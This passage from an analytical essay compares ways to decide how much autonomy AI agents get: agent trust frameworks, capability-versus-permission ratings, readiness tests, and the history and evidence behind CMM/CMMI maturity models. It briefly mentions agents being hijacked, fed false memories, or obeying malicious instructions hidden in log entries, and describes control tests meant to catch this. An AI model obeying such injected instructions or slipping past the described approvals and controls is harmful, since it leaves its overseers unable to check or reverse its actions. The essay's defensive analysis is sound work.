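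AWS also relies less on human reviewers staying attentive. Its system inserts artificial cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of the agent's traffic, and checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order. Reviewers' decisions still affect the safety score, which can be at most 70 for an agent whose proposals they reject 30% of the time. But the artificial cases still provide evidence when a tired reviewer rejects nothing. The design is a template for AWS customers, and AWS gives no results from using it.

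### When the model changes

The comparison with employees fails when a company replaces the language model inside an agent. The agent keeps its name and permissions, but its record comes from the old model. According to RuleMesh, the Agentic Trust Framework resets the whole evaluation when this happens. The Alliance's article has no rule for model changes, so companies following it would have to set their own.

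A full reset is safe but slows promotion. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to reach Principal, so a company that changed its model every three months would never have a Principal agent. It might then put off upgrades, including ones that make the agent safer. But if the company carries the record over unchanged, it treats months of evidence about one model as evidence about another.

shyanming proposes a middle course. A model swap invalidates the evidence until the company has put the new model through a selection of past cases and compared the results. AWS similarly tests a new version before release whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools. Its tests include attempts to hijack the agent or extract data, and one unauthorised tool call in any of these blocks the release. AgentStripes is stricter about releases, since its grade lapses with each new one.

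Retesting takes much less work than starting again, and it should show whether a new model does worse on familiar work. It is less likely to reveal a new kind of mistake, because the old cases come from situations the previous model faced. So a company might reasonably retest the repair agent and still require the engineer's approval again for a few weeks.

### Allowed autonomy at ExxonMobil

Promotion gates can give the impression that an agent deserves more autonomy simply because it performs well. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, reject this. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and rate each system twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company lets it do. The second rating is the "allowed autonomy level":

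| Level | Nickname | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | A person does the task and calls the agent for limited pieces of it |
| A2 | Instructions on | The agent advises and a person acts |
| A3 | Eyes on | The agent acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other safeguard |
| A4 | Mind on | People set goals and limits, and the agent may take irreversible steps without approval |
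| A5 | Mind off | People set policy, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within it |

Reviewers first place the system on a capability scale from C1 to C5, which sets the highest level they may allow. For example, a C3 system can operate at A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is still too high at A1, the system needs a redesign before deployment. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

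They describe two systems in use. One finds gaps in sensor data from drilling, works out the cause and starts jobs to fill them. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed only A3, because a badly run job could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It can reach C3, but the company restricts it to A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well, and there is no independent record to check the system's conclusions against.

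Under the Agentic Trust Framework, months of excellent advice about wells would count towards promotion. Zheng and colleagues would keep the second system at A2 regardless, because a good record doesn't make a bad installation reversible. Their approach seems right. shyanming similarly lets company policy set a ceiling for each kind of action, and the agent's record determines how much autonomy it gets below that ceiling.

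The two deployments are useful examples of how reviewers reason. Zheng and colleagues say the deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they give no counts of errors or incidents before or after the decisions.

### CAGE-1 and the moment before an action

An agent with a good record will still make mistakes, and the company needs some way to stop them before they take effect. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, proposes testing for this directly. CAGE-1 is a framework for deciding whether a company's agent is ready for deployment, and it has five readiness levels:

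- **Level 0, Experimental.** The agent runs in a sandbox with no access to production systems or sensitive data.
- **Level 1, Assisted.** It finds and summarises approved information.
- **Level 2, Supervised.** It prepares actions, and a person approves them.
- **Level 3, Controlled.** It carries out limited actions within defined authority, policy and monitoring.
- **Level 4, Assured.** It runs approved workflows while software enforces policy, and staff can later reconstruct each decision.

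Evaluators score the agent from 0 to 4 in 12 areas, including identity and authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something fails. A score of 2 means someone has documented a control, 3 means software enforces it, and 4 adds monitoring and evidence. Before production, an agent should score at least 3 in the areas that are high-risk for its task. An agent that summarises public help pages needs much less evidence than one that can issue refunds.

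Sure gives the example of a finance agent that receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000. The person asking may create payment requests, but company policy requires a second approval above $50,000. The agent's memory includes an earlier payment to this supplier, and its tools can prepare the new one. To pass the test, the system has to hold the payment, send it for approval and keep a record of why. Evaluators then add the approval and run the same request again to confirm that it goes through. They also feed the agent outdated documents, false memories and requests from people without authority.

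This approach suits the payment company's problem because the company can make the repair agent try to alter payment records at night and check that the attempt fails, instead of waiting to see whether it ever tries. However, Sure's cases are invented examples, so the improvements in their before-and-after scores are not measurements.

### Counting cases instead of weeks

A promotion gate can also depend on the number of cases an agent has handled. Imagine a clinic that lets an AI agent prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the agent's decisions after it makes them, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

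Such a scheme would depend almost entirely on how one agent performs one task. Success with acne cream would not entitle the agent to prescribe anything else, and the clinic's general maturity would not determine when supervision loosens. The short list would also limit the harm a single prescription could do.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that an agent makes an error with the same probability *p* in every case, and that the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run this good would happen only 5% of the time:

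$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same clean run.

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
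|---|---|---|
| 40 (the repair agent's good repairs) | 7.5% | 96% |
| 50 (AWS's scoring window) | 6% | 95% |
| 100 (the clinic's first stage) | 3% | 90% |
| 500 (the clinic's second stage) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These are upper bounds, and the true error rate may be far lower. If the clinic's physician finds no errors in 100 patients, the result is still compatible with an error rate of 3 in 100. Finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of 6 in 1,000, which would mean 60 errors if the clinic went on to treat 10,000 people. A single error among the first 100 patients would raise the bound to nearly 5%.

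This may be good enough for acne cream, since most mistakes would presumably be mild and the patient can stop using the product. But if the payment company wanted to know that its agent will destroy payment records in fewer than one repair in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 repairs without such a failure, which would take more than 800 years at one repair a night.

The calculation also treats the cases as independent and alike, which they often aren't. A hundred repairs of the same fault may provide little more evidence than one. The first 500 patients may differ from later ones, and a repair agent that has worked only through quiet months has no record for the busiest shopping day of the year. Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for inputs on which the agent fails. An agent could process a million ordinary log entries correctly and then obey a malicious instruction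 in the next one.

Supporters of agent-level judgement therefore can't rely on track records alone for dangerous tasks. They also need tests that deliberately create rare conditions, as AWS and Sure propose, and limits on what the agent can damage. Both are still evidence about the agent and its task, so the view needs amending but isn't refuted. The payment company's months of good repairs still justify much less than the company might think.

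### The reply from defenders of maturity gates

An agent's record contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so an organisation that notices none will have clean records however often its agents make errors. Suppose the payment company's staff detect a fraction *d* of the agent's errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the rate of detected errors is *p* × *d*. A clean record of *n* cases puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the detected rate, and therefore about 3/(*dn*) on the true rate. If staff catch half the errors, 500 clean cases support a bound of 1.2%, compared with 0.6% if they caught every error. If they catch one in ten, the bound is 6%, the same as for 50 clean cases with perfect checking.

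Defenders of maturity gates can conclude that the organisation should be judged before the agent. An agent's track record is meaningful only if someone records what the agent did, recognises errors and reverses them. Even the data system at ExxonMobil, which Zheng and colleagues describe as reversible, can damage data without anyone noticing, so the damage may never be reversed.

The agent-level frameworks support this reply in several places:

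- The Agentic Trust Framework comes with three sets of tools. The simplest supports only Interns and Juniors, the next adds Seniors, and only the third, which takes 8 to 12 weeks to install, supports Principals. A company without a risk committee cannot promote an agent to Principal at all.
- Zheng and colleagues added their levels to a governance programme that had been running for two years, with trained risk advisers and a dashboard for tracking projects. They expect a system to move from A2 to A3 as the company's means of undoing changes improve.
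- Sure acknowledges that CAGE-1 depends on the controls around the agent. If a company's identity data is wrong or its policies are ambiguous, the evaluation can reveal this but cannot fix it.

Recording and demotion are also harder to build than they sound. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's own governance toolkit with the Agentic Trust Framework. As of April 2026, the toolkit kept its baselines of normal agent behaviour only in memory and did not save them between sessions. Its packages used different names for the field that identifies an agent. It had several ways to reduce an agent's privileges but no single controller to coordinate them, so a demotion in one part of the system might leave permissions in place elsewhere. A company also can't demote an agent it doesn't know about. Woodruff reports that the security start-up Token Security found 600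 ungoverned agents at one large American company within 24 hours.

Supporters of agent-level judgement can accept nearly all of this and still reject a maturity gate, because a company can have logging, detection and rollback without a high maturity rating across all its processes. It can also measure its detection rate by planting errors and counting how many staff catch, which provides more relevant evidence than a general rating. The two approaches already overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released for open review in June, places the Agentic Trust Framework inside a wider scheme for governing agents.

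Agent-level judgement lacks an independent reviewer. At the payment company, the people who want the agent to work unsupervised would also keep its record, choose its tests and approve its promotion. A customer could not easily check their work for every agent and every release.

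## The case that maturity levels mainly produce paperwork

An outside appraisal would give customers the independent check that agent-level judgement lacks. But appraisers rely mainly on documents and interviews, and sceptics think that organisations respond by getting better at both. The payment company could write an agent policy, an incident plan and a rollback procedure within a month while its engineers went on repairing servers as before. Software engineers have argued about this since at least 1991, when defence contracts were at stake.

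### The dispute over 85 questions

In July 1991, Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan published a critique in IEEE Software of the "software capability evaluations" that the US government used to judge contractors. Evaluators worked out a contractor's maturity level from its answers to 85 yes/no questions. Bollinger and McGowan thought the grading was unfair and its basis too narrow. In an update, *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (2009), they still called the answers "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts.

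Watts Humphrey and Bill Curtis of the SEI replied in the same issue, in *Comments on 'a critical look'* (1991), that the SEI told evaluators not to base their recommendations on maturity grades. Evaluators learned instead to compare the strengths and weaknesses of each bidder's processes, as Curtis explained in *A Mature View of the CMM*. So the model's developers wanted buyers to use something closer to a continuous profile than a staged level. Buyers did not reliably follow this advice. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) describes software organisations under pressure to reach set levels, such as Level 3, without adequate evidence for the assumptions behind those levels.

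Bollinger and McGowan also doubted the statistical reliability of the scoring. Humphrey and Curtis answered that the questions for Levels 2 and 3 had an internal consistency of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Internal consistency is high when organisations that do well on one question tend to do well on the others. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire*, later tested the questionnaire on other data and also found it very consistent. This answers only part of the criticism, because a company that is good at writing procedures may answer yes to nearly every question about them, and its answers will agree with each other even if its software is bad.

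Bollinger raised a more basic objection on the discussion network Usenet in 1992, which Kambic (1992) quotes at length in *Re: SEI Process Maturity Model*. Bollinger had attended an SEI training course where Humphrey talked almost entirely about detecting holes in copper sheets. A copper mill makes the same thing repeatedly, so any departure from the recipe is a fault. Software developers design something new each time, and Bollinger thought that managers who confused the two would watch the wrong indicators. He added that nobody could check the claims about the top levels, because no organisation had reached them when Humphrey devised the model.

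Kambic agreed that software development is design but replied that designers can also study how defects get into their work. "Process improvement is proven. The particular maturity model is not," he wrote, adding that people had to start somewhere. This is a sensible attitude towards a guide, which a company can drop if it doesn't help, but a much weaker defence of a gate that customers or regulators impose.

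By 2009 Bollinger and McGowan had become more favourable, describing CMMI as the best available answer to the question of which constraints are necessary, but not sufficient, for truly important software systems. A maturity gate could fit this view only if reaching Level 3 were one of several conditions for letting the repair agent work unsupervised.

### Bach's attack and Curtis's reply

James Bach, who worked on software processes at the packaged-software company Borland, attacked the use of the model as a general guide to better software in *The Immaturity of CMM* (Bach, 1994). He said he did not know whether it suited its original purpose of evaluating contractors. Several of his objections still matter for gates, and Curtis's reply is just as useful because Curtis concedes more in it than he seems to.

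Bach complained that CMM had no theory behind it, only the experience of "very knowledgeable people", and that other knowledgeable people could write a different model with an equal claim to be right. Curtis answered that the model applied established principles of quality management, chiefly that nobody can improve a process they cannot repeat. A golf instructor, for example, can do little for a beginner who swings differently each time. He added that more than 500 software professionals reviewed new versions of the model. The golf example is a plausible reason to put repeatable work first, but the review is weaker support for the model, because a large group of experts can share a mistake.

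Bach also criticised the order of the levels. CMM puts defect prevention at Level 5, yet Borland, which he placed at Level 1, already held reviews after each project to learn from its mistakes. Curtis replied that CMM did not forbid a company from adopting higher-level practices early, but that these practices might not survive. He wrote that peer review of code is very effective but is among the first practices dropped when a project gets an absurdly short schedule, so a company should first learn to make realistic commitments.

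This is a better argument for building controls in order than maturity models for agents usually offer. It also counts against a staged gate, because an appraiser would learn more about a single practice by checking whether the company still follows it in a bad week than by looking up the company's level.

Bach's best-known charge was that CMM "reveres process, but ignores people". He doubted that any written process could make talent less important, and noted that nobody has reduced good chess to a series of steps that a human player can follow. Curtis replied that Humphrey had called attracting the best people vital, and that CMM dealt with how talented people coordinate. A company that relies on a hero can repeat a success only by assigning the same hero again. If the payment company's agent damages a database, a brilliant engineer may recover the data faster than a team with a good manual,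 but that engineer may not be available.

As counterexamples, Bach listed Microsoft, Borland and other innovative companies as Level 1, and said IBM had "made a real mess" of an air traffic control project even though a government auditor had told him the company scored high. Curtis replied that most of the personal computer software companies of 1983 and 1984 had since disappeared, so the survivors gave too favourable a picture. He also cited IBM officials who admitted that the project had bypassed many of the company's standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule.

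Curtis's explanation defends IBM's processes but weakens the case for relying on its high rating, which did not ensure that staff would follow those processes under pressure. Anyone using a rating to decide what an agent may do would want to know whether staff will follow them.

Bach and Curtis largely agreed in criticising the pursuit of levels for their own sake, which Bach called "level envy". Curtis recalled executives repeating "Level 5 by 1995!" and then quietly settling for Level 2 or 3. He wrote that when everyone involved wants a particular result, "the assessment process reverts to an audit and the answers are canned." A maturity gate would make this worse, because a company that missed the level would lose permissions as well as prestige.

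### Whether the paperwork actually grew

Goldenson and colleagues report a survey of 138 people in 56 American and Canadian organisations, one to three years after CMM-based assessments. Over 80% said that their processes had not become more bureaucratic and that technical creativity had not suffered. Only 4% called the assessment counterproductive. Among commercial and government organisations, the more mature ones had fewer paperwork requirements.

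The survey included senior developers as well as the managers in charge of improvement, who had a reason to praise their own work. The groups' answers did not differ consistently, so the result is hard to dismiss as public relations. Still, the survey collected opinions, and the organisations used the assessments to guide their own improvement. Staff might answer differently if a contract or an agent's permissions depended on the assessment.

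Bach softened his criticism a little in a 1999 postscript. He called CMM "useful and benign" as a list of issues to address, and objected only when people adopted it as a philosophy of good engineering.

### Capabilities and outcomes instead of levels

Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, renewed the attack for a generation of companies that release software many times a day. Their book draws on over 23,000 survey responses from more than 2,000 organisations, and identifies 24 capabilities that they believe improve software delivery, such as version control, automated testing and monitoring. In a passage that TechTarget reprinted as *DevOps Research and Assessment team dispels maturity model myths*, they give four reasons for dropping maturity models:

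- Companies aim to "arrive" at a mature state and then consider themselves finished.
- The models prescribe the same path for every team, whatever its systems and goals.
- Most of them measure technical proficiency or installed tools without connecting these to results.
- The levels stay fixed while technology and business change.

Some of these objections have reasonable answers in CMMI. Its Level 5 requires continuing improvement, ratings expire, and a continuous profile lets a company choose what to work on, so the first objection fits executives' behaviour better than it fits the model. The third is harder to answer because a maturity level records practices, whereas Forsgren and colleagues want teams to choose an outcome, measure it, and work on whichever capabilities improve it.

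At the payment company, suitable outcomes might be how often a change to production causes a failure and how long staff take to restore service. A customer would learn more about the danger of unsupervised repairs from these figures than from written procedures. However, a company that has never run an unsupervised agent has no such figures for one, just as the Pentagon had none for software that nobody had written yet. Measured outcomes from changes made by people could fill part of the gap.

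The evidence for the alternative has limits too. Each study by Forsgren and colleagues surveyed different organisations at one point in time, so they could compare strong and weak performers but not track what happened when a company switched from levels to capabilities. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote one of the book's forewords, warns that the surveys record subjective perceptions and wonders how well the sample represents the industry. He also admits that the conclusions match what he already advocated. The book makes a good case for measuring results, but it does not test maturity models against any alternative.

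### A wrong measure or a false one

Curtis said in an interview in TechTarget's *CMMI* that neither CMM nor CMMI "is a quality standard" in effect, since a high-maturity organisation has processes in place but can still ship defects. He also said that some Level 5 assessments had been inaccurate. These are separate problems, although critics often treat them as one.

Suppose the payment company has a rollback procedure for every change its agent makes. Engineers might follow it faithfully, but if it restores the web servers and not the payment records, the company's rating would be accurate and the rated practice still wouldn't prevent the harm. Or the procedure could be one that would work perfectly if used, but the rating would be false because nobody has opened the document since the appraisal.

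More rigorous appraisals would catch the unopened document but not the useless procedure. Finding useless procedures requires comparing levels with results, as researchers have done for CMM levels and software defects. If levels measured the wrong thing, even honest ratings would fail to predict results, whereas if the problem were false ratings, levels should predict results well at companies that really follow the practices. A rating can be false because the appraisal was inflated, or because the company passed an honest audit and then let its practices lapse.

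### How formal structure separates from daily work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation in 1977. Organisations need customers, regulators and investors to see them as legitimate, and these outsiders expect certain structures, such as a safety department or a written quality policy. Adopting one can make an organisation look legitimate whether or not it helps the work. If the structure gets in the way, managers can keep it to satisfy outsiders while staff do what they think the job requires, which sociologists call decoupling.

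Symbolic adoption is decoupling applied to a standard. Bach noticed it in software companies, where efforts to make a process official often produced an oversimplified public process alongside "a rich private process that must be practiced undercover". The private process may well be better, so decoupling need not involve fraud or even laziness. But an appraiser who rates the public process learns little about what will happen when an agent fails.

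A certificate may pay for itself even if nothing inside the company changes. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a qualification can work as a signal, using the example of a college degree. An employer cannot observe ability directly, but a degree is informative if able people find it cheaper to obtain. For a company certificate worth *V* to its holder, the signal separates good companies from bad ones when

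$$c_{\text{good}} < V < c_{\text{bad}}$$

where the two values of *c* are the costs of obtaining it. Say that certification costs a well-run company $200,000 and a badly run one $600,000, since the second has more to fix. If the certificate brings in $400,000, only the well-run company will buy it, and customers can trust it. Now suppose a maturity gate adds agent permissions to the benefits and raises the value to $1 million. Both companies will buy it.

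If the badly run company has to spend its $600,000 fixing its problems to pass, the gate has worked and both companies are safe to hire. If it can pass with $100,000 worth of documents, the certificate no longer distinguishes between them, and the gate has mainly created business for consultants.

### CMM as a signal in India

Indian software exporters were enthusiastic users of CMM, partly because distant customers had little else to judge them by. Gao and Gopal (2007), in *To CMM or Not to CMM?*, followed 66 of these firms, which together accounted for about 65% of India's IT services exports, from 1997 to 2002. About two-thirds obtained Level 3 certification during the study. Firms with lower costs and higher exports were more likely to seek it, as were firms whose competitors already had it.

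Certified firms went on to export more, after allowing for size, age and other differences. Most of the gain came in the first year, and the estimated effect a year later was less than a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern fits a certificate that works as a signal, because customers learn about it once, whereas better working methods should keep increasing exports.

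The effect on costs was much weaker. Operating costs averaged about 85% of sales, and certification appeared to cut that share by four to seven percentage points. The effect disappeared when Gao and Gopal corrected for the possibility that firms likely to do well anyway had chosen certification, although this test used only 38 firms. The later journal article, *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, reports higher exports and no significant effect on costs, and concludes that signalling fits the results better than efficiency gains or institutional theories such as Meyer and Rowan's.

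This study helps sceptics because it undermines the inference from commercial success to better practice. A company that wins contracts after reaching Level 3 may simply have become easier to trust from a distance. The study does not show that the certificates were meaningless. The firms that obtained them were already more cost-effective than their rivals, so a certificate could still have been a truthful signal. Gao and Gopal had no measure of software quality and could not tell whether customers got better software.

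Certification also loses value as a signal when more firms have it. *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling*, which also used data on Indian software firms, found that a firm's exports gained more from CMM certification when fewer of its competitors had it. If every supplier needs Level 3 before it may run powerful agents, customers will soon need another way to tell suppliers apart.

### Certificates for quality and for safety

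Researchers have studied symbolic adoption most closely outside software, especially with ISO 9000, a family of international standards for quality management. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* draws on 65 in-depth interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight Spanish firms that had adopted the standard over a long period. What the firms did and what they said about ISO 9000 did not match. The reasons lay largely in circumstances inside the firms, which would surprise followers of Meyer and Rowan. Symbolic adoption might therefore continue even if customers stopped demanding certificates.

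*ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* draws on almost 50 interviews with people from eight firms, held away from the workplace to avoid the idealised picture that people often give of the standard. Some respondents were enthusiasts, but others were "ceremonial integrators" or dissidents, and support for the system was often superficial. Eight firms are too few to show how common the problem is, but interviews like these can reveal things that an audit would miss. Maturity appraisers usually interview people on site, while their employer is waiting for a rating.

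The best evidence on the other side concerns workplace injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing occupational health and safety. Like CMMI, it requires processes and procedures, not particular results. They combined certification bodies' records for 1995 to 2016 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces. The comparison involved roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a company that sells such certification.

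Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have credited the standard with safety they already had. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. Suppose two factories each have 100 injuries a year. One gets certified and its injuries fall to 72, while the other's fall to 90. The second factory's drop suggests that the first would have reached 90 anyway, so certification gets credit only for the 20% drop from 90 to 72.

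The study estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. BSI overstates this result by calling it conclusive proof. A new manager might have brought in both the certificate and better safety habits, and employers keep the injury records, so some of the fall could reflect less reporting. Still, such a large estimated reduction in injuries is hard to reconcile with the view that certification produces only paperwork.

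The Spanish interviews and the American injury data can both be right. If all the certified workplaces had started with similar numbers of injuries and half had changed nothing, the other half would have needed to cut their injuries by about 40% to produce an average cut of 20%. An insurer covering hundreds of companies could use that average, but a customer deciding whether to let the payment company's agent run unsupervised at night needs to know which half the company is in. The customer could learn more by asking the engineer on call, without warning, to stop the agent and undo its last change.

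## Whether higher CMM and CMMI levels predict better software

Few customers can test a supplier's engineers without warning, so many would fall back on its maturity level. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether companies at higher levels really produce better software. Researchers have compared levels with defects, costs and schedules since the early 1990s, and their results bear on three separate claims:

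- Organisations at higher levels produce better software on average.
- Knowing an organisation's level improves a forecast that already allows for things like the size of the project and the skill of the staff.
- Rising a level causes an organisation to produce better software.

A gate based on maturity levels could pick out companies that build better software even if reaching a higher level did not itself improve the software. For example, large companies might tend to have both high ratings and good engineers. But a customer could then learn as much from a company's size, and the gate would stop working once companies sought ratings just to pass it.

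*Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) calls the link between an assessment score and later performance "predictive validity". It points out that all assessment models assume this link exists.

### Thirteen volunteers

In a 1993 SEI survey, people who worked on process improvement ranked figures on its benefits as their most pressing need. The SEI then asked 20 early users of CMM for whatever data they had. Seven dropped out, for reasons such as being unable to release their data. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994) reports the results from the other 13.

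Five of these organisations supplied figures on defects that customers reported after release. The yearly reductions ranged from 10% to 94%, with a median of 39%. The organisation with the median figure sustained it for nine years, which leaves about 1% of the original rate (0.61⁹). The two largest reductions covered 18 months or less and are harder to credit to CMM, because defect reports would probably have fallen at both organisations anyway. One had a major release near the start of the period and wrote much less new code afterwards, and the other began with an unusually high defect rate.

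Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged these limits. All 13 organisations had good experiences with process improvement, and the data came from divisions and projects that had succeeded. The organisations were also changing other things, such as their staff, and some may have improved one measure at the expense of another that they didn't report. The SEI recommended treating the results as "indicators of what is possible, given a supportive environment".

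The report's case studies show more clearly how the improvements came about. The computer company Bull began inspecting designs and code at its Phoenix site in April 1990, and assessors still placed the site at Level 1 that September. One team skipped inspections, found during testing that each defect took about four times as long to find and fix as on past projects with inspections, and went back to inspecting. Bull also started inspecting its repairs, and the number of faulty repairs halved, even though only about 13% of these inspections found anything. Herbsleb and colleagues suggest that maintainers may have worked more carefully because they knew someone would check.

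This is good evidence for inspections, but Bull benefited from them without a high maturity level. A customer worried about the payment company's repairs might therefore ask first whether anyone inspects them, and then what the company's level is.

### Cost and schedule on Air Force contracts

In the early 1990s the US Air Force considered requiring Level 3 of every bidder on its software contracts. Two Air Force captains, Flowe and Thordahl, saw that there was little quantitative evidence for this policy and made it the subject of their master's thesis, *A Correlational Study of the SEI's Capability Maturity Model* (1994). They matched contractors' ratings with the cost and schedule records of projects from around the time of each rating, and interviewed project staff about circumstances that might have affected the results.

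One study compared contractors at Levels 1 to 3 on two standard indices. The cost index divides the budgeted cost of the completed work by its actual cost, so a project that spent $1 million on work budgeted at $800,000 scores 0.8. The schedule index compares the completed work with the work scheduled to be complete by the same date. Contractors at higher levels generally did better on both. Lawlis and colleagues later published results from the same data. El Emam and Goldenson then reanalysed the data to address some questions about method and reached the same conclusions.

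This sample is more convincing than the SEI's volunteers because the contracts required companies to report their costs and progress, so a contractor could not hide a bad project. The captains had also hoped to study quality, but their main results concern only cost and schedule. A contractor can stay within budget by asking for a generous one, and its software may still be full of defects. Level 2 is largely about planning and tracking work, so it is not very surprising that contractors who reached it kept closer to their plans. This gives the Air Force some reason to prefer them, but it would be a weak reason to trust the payment company's agent with a database.

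### Whether the level adds to a forecast

An experienced buyer can already make a rough forecast from the size of a project and the people working on it. A level is useful to this buyer only if it adds something. El Emam and Birk describe two studies that tested this directly:

- Clark (1997) studied the effort that projects took. After he allowed for size and staff experience, projects took less effort where more of CMM's process areas were in place.
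- Krishnan and Kellner (1998) studied defects in delivered software. After they allowed for size and the capability of the staff, projects that had implemented more of CMM's process areas delivered fewer defects.

The evidence on defects is not strong. Agrawal and Chari note in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* that Krishnan and Kellner's result was significant at the 10% level. Chance alone could produce a link this strong up to one time in ten, and researchers usually require no more than one in twenty.

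Both studies also measured how much of CMM an organisation had implemented, which differs from its staged level. The payment company in the earlier planning example would score highly on such a measure despite being at Level 1. The results are therefore better evidence for using a detailed profile than for setting a gate at Level 3.

Research on 34 projects at two Indian companies gives another reason to prefer a profile, because a single level would hide differences between types of practice. According to El Emam and Birk, Gopal and colleagues (1999) divided CMM's practices into two groups. Technical practices, such as managing requirements and tracking versions, were associated with less effort but longer schedules. Quality practices, such as training and peer review, were associated with less rework but more effort overall.

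McGarry and colleagues (1998) found weaker results still when they compared 15 projects within one organisation, using an adapted version of CMM. Every relationship between maturity and performance was in the expected direction, but none of the evidence was strong. With so few projects, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### One division over twelve years

The best-known research on CMM followed one division of a large information technology company as its maturity rose, which avoids comparing companies that can differ in many other ways. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) reports data on 30 of the division's software products. The division wrote 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996 for a system to plan material resources.

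The fullest analysis came two years later, in Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*. They measured quality as the inverse of defect density, using defects found in system and acceptance testing. A product with half as many defects per line therefore had twice the quality. The 1998 paper gives the form of the equation:

$$\ln(\text{quality}) = a + b\,\ln(\text{maturity}) + c\,\ln(\text{size}) + d\,\ln(\text{complexity})$$

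The coefficient *b* is roughly the percentage by which quality rises when maturity rises by 1%, for products of the same size and complexity.

Products developed at higher maturity had better quality. Higher maturity also required more development effort, presumably because reviews and documentation take time, but the better quality saved even more effort on rework, so products took less time and effort overall. In the 1998 analysis, a 1% rise in quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort.

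These results are stronger evidence of causation than the Air Force data. The products came from the same division and belonged to the same system, so differences between companies can't explain the results. But the division also gained experience and presumably acquired better tools during those 12 years. Any improvement in quality from these changes would look like an effect of the rising maturity level.

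The evidence is less certain for defects that reach users. Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, followed just over 30 products through development, acceptance testing and live use. The link between maturity and quality was very clear in development, where chance alone would produce one as strong less than 0.1% of the time. In live use, the figure was 5.8% by one estimation method and 3.6% by another, both from a lenient test that counts only results in the predicted direction.

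These figures for live use cover only the direct effect of maturity. Quality also carried over from one stage to the next, so a division that prevented defects during design had fewer to find later. The total benefit for users was therefore probably larger than the direct effect, although it is much less certain than the effect on defects in development.

### What one level is worth

Agrawal and Chari give the coefficient for maturity as 1.589, so a 1% increase in maturity went with a 1.589% increase in quality. An increase of 1% means little on a scale with five levels, but the equation can turn the coefficient into an estimate for each level. With size and complexity held constant, quality is proportional to maturity to the power 1.589. Defect density is the inverse of quality, so moving from level *m* to level *n* multiplies it by

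$$\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{-1.589}$$

For a move from Level 1 to Level 2, the formula gives 2 to the power −1.589, or about 0.33, so defect density would fall by about two-thirds. The table applies the formula to a product that would have 10 defects per thousand lines at Level 1.

| Level | Defects per 1,000 lines | Fall from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – |
| 2 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 47% |
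| 4 | 1.1 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 30% |

If these figures applied everywhere, a product made at Level 3 would have 83% fewer defects than one made at Level 1, and customers would have an excellent reason to insist on Level 3. Some case studies report improvements of this size. Agrawal and Chari cite a Motorola software unit whose defect density fell by 86% as it rose from Level 2 to Level 5, compared with the 77% that the formula predicts.

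But the calculation treats the level numbers as amounts of maturity. Level 2 counts as twice as mature as Level 1, and Level 4 as twice as mature as Level 2, so both steps must reduce defects by the same two-thirds. The SEI ranked the levels but never claimed that their numbers measured amounts of maturity. The shrinking gains in the table therefore come partly from the choice of equation, although the 1998 paper also reports that the division's quality improved at a diminishing rate.

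The last two rows may also go beyond the data. A later study of what appears to be the same division reports that it rose from Level 1 to Level 3 in its first 12 years. If so, none of the 30 products came from Level 4 or 5, and the formula extrapolates from lower levels. These rows are very weak evidence for a company deciding whether to pay for Level 5.

### Whether serious defects fall too

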